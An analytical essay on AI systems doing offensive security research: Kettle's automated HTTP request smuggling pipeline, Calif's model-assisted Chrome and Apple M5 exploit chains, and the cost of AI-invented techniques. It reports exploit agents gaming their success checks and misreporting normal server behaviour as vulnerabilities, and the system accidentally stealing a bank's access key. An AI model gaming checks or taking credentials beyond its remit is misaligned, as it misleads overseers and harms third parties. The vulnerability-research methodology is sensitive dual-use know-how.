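Kettle built the HTTP Terminator, an automated system, to test whether AI can do original security research. It looks for new forms of HTTP request smuggling, in which two servers treat the same request as ending at different points.

The system copies Kettle's own four-stage method. It generates ideas, tests them, turns the ones that work into attacks with real consequences, and uses each finding to prompt more ideas. Kettle also wanted to push the system until it failed, to see where a person could still contribute.

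### When a hint makes a model less inventive

Kettle first looked for ways to get better ideas out of a model by testing whether it could come up with the ruler, the method he had kept unpublished. The best OpenAI and Anthropic models then available never found it when he asked an open question, and found it 5% of the time when he asked a narrower one. He expected the older method that had led him to the ruler to be a useful hint, but adding it lowered the success rate to 0%.

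The older method involves both timing a response and using a length limit to learn something. Only the second idea leads to the ruler, but the models kept proposing timing attacks. Kettle calls this anchoring, or sticking too closely to whatever is in the prompt. He concluded that every extra sentence in a prompt carries some risk of it.

He doesn't report how many times he asked each question, so the fall from 5% to 0% is weak evidence by itself. If he asked 20 times, a model with a true success rate of 5% would still fail all 20 about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The answers themselves are better evidence, because the models fixated on the same irrelevant part of the hint.

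Shortly before publication, Kettle repeated the test with newer models. With the same hint, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the Android exploits, succeeded 30% of the time. He gives no score for that model without the hint, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the hint rather than from a better model. But anchoring now looks more like a weakness of particular models than a permanent limit.

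### Fifteen thousand starting points

When Kettle asked a model directly for new smuggling methods, it mostly gave him old ones, and he saw no point in repeating the same question 10,000 times. Human researchers often read technical standards for inspiration, so he had the system do this too. It took 138 documents that define how web and email software should behave and split them into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. A model proposed one to five candidate attacks for each fragment, and about 30,000 remained after the system removed duplicates.

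Anchoring, a model's tendency to stick closely to its prompt, becomes useful when the prompt contains a different small fragment of text each time, because each fragment should lead to different ideas. A short fragment also gives the model little else to fixate on. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), a practitioner's review of the work, highlights the finding that more context can make a model less creative as one of the most interesting.

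Most of the 30,000 candidates were modest ideas, even if nobody had published them. Each was a possible new way to trigger a known kind of attack, which usually makes it a variant. Some worked only in odd circumstances. One came from a fragment about sending data before a secure connection is fully set up, and it worked on only one website, which had an unusual combination of servers.

### A test that does not know what to expect

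Kettle considers the testing stage the most important part of the system. It begins with a harmless request that always gets the same response from a website. The system then sends a candidate attack over a separate connection and checks whether the response to the harmless request changes. If it does, the candidate has probably interfered with someone else's traffic, which is what request smuggling does.

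The test doesn't assume what the changed response will look like, so it can detect kinds of smuggling that Kettle has never heard of. Making it stricter would limit it to what its designer expected, and making it looser would produce so many false alarms that the good results would be hard to find, especially among 30,000 candidates. As a compromise, Kettle followed up each change with known forms of attack to see whether the new trigger fitted one of them.

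The system ran on a single rented server and tested 30,000 websites whose owners allow such research. To avoid disrupting them, it sent each domain less than one request per second. At that rate, trying every candidate on one site takes more than eight hours, even at one request each. The system also varies and combines candidates, and Kettle says it would eventually try more than a billion on every site, which would take over 30 years. An attacker who can run a copy of the target privately, as Heelan described for exploit development, doesn't have this problem.

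By the time Kettle moved on to the next stage, the system had found roughly 700 vulnerable targets, or about 2% of the websites. One candidate exposed more than 200 of them, including an American bank, and worked on several makes of server. The candidate came from a line in a standard about how to process a certain kind of response. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that line, because he was looking for problems with requests.

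The model's reasoning about this candidate was partly wrong. Its plan put the attack in a particular part of the message, which failed on every target, but combining the same trigger with a standard form of attack worked. Testing variations of a model's plan can therefore uncover a useful idea even when the exact plan fails.

### From a finding to an attack

In the third stage, AI agents tried to build working attacks against the vulnerable targets. Kettle gave them the difficult goal of making a website send one visitor's response to another, because researchers had studied this less than easier goals.

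He found that the models understood this kind of attack very badly. Even the most capable ones reported normal server behaviour as a vulnerability, a mistake he associates with poorly trained beginners, and clearer instructions didn't stop it. The agents also found ways to pass his checks without a successful attack. One was to describe the victim's expected response so that it matched the response to the agent's own attack.

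Kettle dealt with this by having ordinary code, which the agents couldn't edit, decide whether an attack had worked. He closed each loophole as he found it and eventually eliminated false positives. Each step also started with a fresh context and received only evidence and scripts from the one before, so that one agent's bad reasoning would not mislead the next. Most of the human contribution at this stage was careful engineering rather than inventing attacks.

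The agents also ran into a problem that had no good published solution. When the back server sends an unexpected second response, the front server may detect it and close the connection before the attack succeeds. The only known remedy was to send many requests very quickly, which often failed and could take the website down.

Kettle had an agent brainstorm sixteen ideas and test all of them on every target, and one survived the tests. That idea is to make the back server hold its extra response until another visitor's request arrives, which removes the race between the attacker and the front server. Kettle reports that the technique was extremely effective on every target whose back server met one condition.

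This is better evidence of invention than the 30,000 triggers. The idea works with different triggers and servers, Kettle tested it on live websites, and it replaces the known remedy with one based on another principle. It seems to meet the standard for a new technique, and Kettle is unusually well placed to know whether anyone had published it.

One success in sixteen may understate how good the ideas were, because some of the other fifteen may have failed due to faults in the test. Kettle was surprised that all fifteen had failed and was about to investigate, but he got interested in something else first.

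### Following up a discovery

The final stage, which Kettle calls the cascade, uses each finding as inspiration for more. He had always done this in his own work without thinking much about it. A finding nobody else knows about is a particularly good source of ideas, because others haven't had the chance to follow it up.

The first cascade began when a bug in Kettle's testing code garbled one of the candidates, and the garbled version caused an investment website to leak some of its memory. Kettle realized the system was probably triggering other dangerous behaviour and missing it, because it checked only for smuggling. He added a detector for strange responses, which soon flagged the server that sent two responses to one request. That behaviour was the possible attack class he never managed to exploit.

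While looking for a better example, Kettle extended the detector again, and this time it led to a zero-day in Apache Traffic Server, which is widely used web software. The candidate that led to it came from a model that had not followed its instructions and had written a different kind of attack. Luck played a large part in this, but Kettle analysed every finding in the chain and oversaw every change to the detector.

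Kettle then tried to automate the process. His system gave a model the evidence for each finding and the fragment that had inspired it, then prompted it for possible explanations and whether any of them had wider consequences. The models made useful small connections but had difficulty with bigger ones that Kettle could see himself. Their answers improved slightly when he told them they weren't thinking big enough. Similarly, one of Anthropic's researchers had to urge a model to aim higher before it improved the attack on AES.

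The new smuggling triggers from this stage led to only a few small findings. Kettle suspects that the 30,000 earlier candidates had already covered most of the possibilities. The system also produced ideas for other kinds of attack, which he had included as an afterthought. Two of these are unproven leads, one about servers that copy part of a request into their response and the other about caches that might save a piece of a page as if it were the whole page.

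The third was shared-parser confusion, which the system arrived at while analysing one of the many successful uses of the trigger that had exposed more than 200 websites. It noted that the rule involved was written for responses, so a server that parses requests and responses with the same code would wrongly apply it to requests. In some runs, it extended this idea from that one rule to every feature meant for responses.

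Kettle saw the wider implications of this finding. It explained puzzling behaviour he had noticed before, such as servers acting on an instruction in a request even though that instruction makes sense only in a response. He writes that neither he nor the system would have discovered it alone.

### Autonomous invention with an expert in the loop

Kettle claims that AI can do novel security research autonomously, and that a researcher can build the system, step back and "watch the findings rain". He credits the system with inventing and proving many new triggers, one new pattern of smuggling, and the technique that survived from the sixteen ideas. But he also claims that the system's real value appears only when a researcher takes part in the cascade.

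Accounts of the work tend to emphasize either the system's autonomy or the human contribution. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026), the announcement from Kettle's employer, describes an autonomous system that invents attack techniques. WorldPing's brief on a WIRED article, both titled *The Most Dangerous AI Hacking Techniques Still Have Humans in the Loop*, describes Kettle as discovering how effective AI can be when combined with human expertise. The podcast Risky Business comes closer to covering both, acknowledging in its notes that AI can do genuinely novel security research but warning listeners not to expect it from a single prompt.

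The WIRED headline is hard to reconcile with the damage shown so far. The automated first stage produced the trigger that exposed more than 200 websites. The system also accidentally stole a bank's long-lived access key while developing an attack when Kettle was away from his computer. Shared-parser confusion may be more dangerous than either, but that is still a prediction.

Kettle's two claims are compatible if they apply to inventions of different sizes. The system found triggers and one transferable technique without help during the search, but a person had to recognize the candidate for a new attack class. The argument for a human bottleneck mostly concerns transferable techniques, so Kettle's first claim is enough to challenge it, at least for web servers.

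It is less clear why the larger discovery needed Kettle. The system could automatically test smuggling triggers but not other kinds of attack, so he reviewed those ideas in place of an automated verifier. He thinks autonomous cascades are possible, but that the design of the testing stage and the ability of the models both limit them. The models do have difficulty making broad connections, but a system with a wider range of tests might need less human help.

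In another episode, a faulty test made the human contribution look larger than it was. Kettle investigated a strange result from one of Meta's servers and described it to two collaborators, who used the same idea to break into another organization's login server. He wondered why the system had missed that server. The system had already come up with the idea, but a bug in his testing code had been breaking every candidate of this type. Once he fixed the bug, many attacks that the system had invented months earlier began to work, including one that affected most of a bank's public infrastructure.

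"Autonomous" also needs qualification, because an expert designed every stage. Kettle chose the field, the reading material and the test, and modelled the process on how he does research himself. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), his summary for executives, concludes that an expert can greatly amplify an AI research system, reversing the usual idea that AI amplifies experts. But an expert doesn't have to supply this expertise again for each discovery. Kettle has released the system's source code, so people without his expertise can now use some of his judgement.

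### A Chrome exploit chain

The security firm Calif worked more closely with its models. Its *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026) describes how three people, working part-time, used Gemini, Claude and Codex to build a chain of exploits against Chrome. The chain used five vulnerabilities, three to take over the process that displays web pages and two to move into the more privileged process that handles graphics. The team found the first vulnerability in March 2026 and had a reliable exploit by early June. Google paid $117,000 in rewards.

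Calif estimates that a leading offensive security company would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work. This is the team's professional judgement, since nobody ran the comparison. Still, the three months are more impressive because the person who found all the bugs had almost no background in browser research.

People supplied most of the direction. They decided what information to give the models, asked for a shortlist of likely bugs, and discussed each candidate before accepting or rejecting it. Calif considers the choice of information decisive in finding the flaws. Kettle also found that what a model reads strongly affects what it proposes, although he automated much of the selection by splitting up standards documents.

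One important idea came from Claude. The team could read memory in the graphics process, but the contents came back as coordinates drawn on the screen as pixels, and nobody knew how to recover the original bytes exactly. Claude suggested using Sterbenz's lemma. Computers usually round the results of calculations with fractional numbers, but the lemma guarantees that subtraction is exact when the two numbers are within a factor of two of each other. The team used this to recover the bytes without errors.

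In Boden's terms this is a combination, because both the lemma and the problem of making sense of leaked memory were already known. The model made the useful connection between them when the experts could not.

The reverse happened when Calif left Claude to adapt the exploit from a testing tool for V8 to Chrome. The testing tool had a command for interrupting a program, which Chrome does not offer to web pages. Claude tried many strategies, but not forging the internal signal that the command produces. After a four-word hint from the team, it immediately worked out the rest.

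This is probably the best example in either project of a human bottleneck. Claude could carry out the step but did not think of it, and could not finish without it. How much this proves depends on how hard Claude searched, and Calif doesn't say how many attempts Claude made or whether several agents worked on the problem, as in the HAWK project. The single hint also shows only that this model had not reached the idea, not that the idea was new to the world.

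The models did most of the delicate work of arranging memory and making the exploit reliable. The team specified how often it should succeed and tested the result. Calif says people could have done the models' part too, but preferred to spend their time on something else.

Calif says the project includes a novel technique for attacking the graphics process on Linux, where the defences are tougher than on Windows. It left the explanation for a later instalment, so readers of the first can't compare the technique with earlier work or tell whether a person or a model thought of it.

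### Five days on Apple's M5

Calif's attack on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip went faster. According to Calif, Bruce Dang found the vulnerabilities on 25 April 2026, Dion Blazakis joined two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif later wrote that going from finding the flaws to a polished exploit took about five days. The exploit let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine despite Apple's memory tagging.

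Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout. Calif says the model found them quickly because they belonged to known classes. It also says that once the model learns how to attack a class of problem, it can handle almost any problem of that type. Neither flaw would surprise an experienced researcher. One made the Mac misinterpret a reply from a malicious file server as a different kind of reply, and the other made it return old contents of memory when a server reported success but sent no data.

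Getting past the new defence was harder, and Calif says human expertise mattered here. That supports the bottleneck argument where it should be strongest, on a new mitigation that few people have written about. But Calif says only that bypassing it autonomously "can be tricky" and doesn't report letting the model try alone. The company also sells security expertise, so it has some reason to stress the value of experts.

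Calif claims the first public exploit for the Mac's kernel on hardware with this defence, which could be true even if the exploit used only known techniques. In its first post, Calif mentions "several techniques" but doesn't say which, if any, are new. It planned to explain its approach at a conference on 5 August and publish a full report afterwards. That report is not among the Apple write-ups that Calif (2026) lists on its website, the latest of which is from 30 September.

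Before revealing its approach, Calif published the two flaws and challenged people, AI systems and mixed teams to write an exploit. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) reports an attempt by an AI agent running on the Kimi K3 model. The agent also wrote the post. After five days, it had an arbitrary write and ways to read the kernel's memory, and it had located the kernel nine times. But its attempt to take full control made the system unstable.

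Calif's team succeeded in about the time the agent took to get part of the way, even though the agent started with a published flaw. This is some evidence for the value of experts, but the two attempts also used different models and operating system versions. The agent's failure is stronger evidence of how well Apple's defences work, because even an arbitrary write wasn't enough for stable control of this Mac.

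### What would an invented technique cost?

If one attempt in 1,000 produced a workable new idea and each attempt cost $300, close to the median cost of a successful Android exploit, the expected cost of an idea would be $300,000. There would still be a 37% chance of finding nothing after spending that much, and a 95% chance of success would take about 3,000 attempts, or $900,000.

This sum assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success and that an automatic test recognizes every good idea. The table shows what happens when these assumptions fail. Where the test raises false alarms or there is no test, the assumed cost of expert time is $5,000 for each idea that needs checking.

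| Situation | Calculation | Expected cost of one good idea |
|---|---|---|
| The test is always right | 1,000 × $300 | $300,000 |
| The test passes 10% of bad ideas | 1,000 × $300 + 101 × $5,000 | $805,000 |
| The test misses 90% of good ideas | 10,000 × $300 | $3 million |
| There is no test, so an expert checks everything | 1,000 × ($300 + $5,000) | $5.3 million |
| Only one attempt in 50 gives an idea not already tried | 50,000 × $300 | $15 million |

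Kettle ran into all of these problems in some form. His agents mistook normal behaviour for successful attacks, a bug in the test hid good candidates for months, and he had no automatic test for ideas about other kinds of attack. The early suggestions also repeated published work, which is why the fragments mattered so much.

If all 1,000 attempts produce the same idea, a $300,000 search has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and spending more doesn't improve it. A large search could be almost worthless if the model keeps returning to the same published technique. Varying the starting points, using different models and recording failed ideas would all help, and none of these requires a person to invent the technique.

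Recent results suggest that $300,000 may be too high an estimate for modest techniques. The Android project's five new methods cost less than $6,000 each, even if the project's whole cost is divided among them, and the upper limit for OpenAI's ten was also well below $300,000. We don't know what a technique as widely useful as return-oriented programming would cost, because no model is known to have invented one. If such a technique were 100 times rarer than the example assumes, it would cost about $30 million, which a large government could afford but most criminals could not.

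Building a good test takes expert time too, but the test can be reused for every later attempt. Kettle therefore advises anyone building such a system to work out the test before collecting sources of inspiration. For researchers who would rather work by hand and don't want AI to reach the same discoveries first, Kettle recommends picking a topic where automatic testing is extremely difficult.
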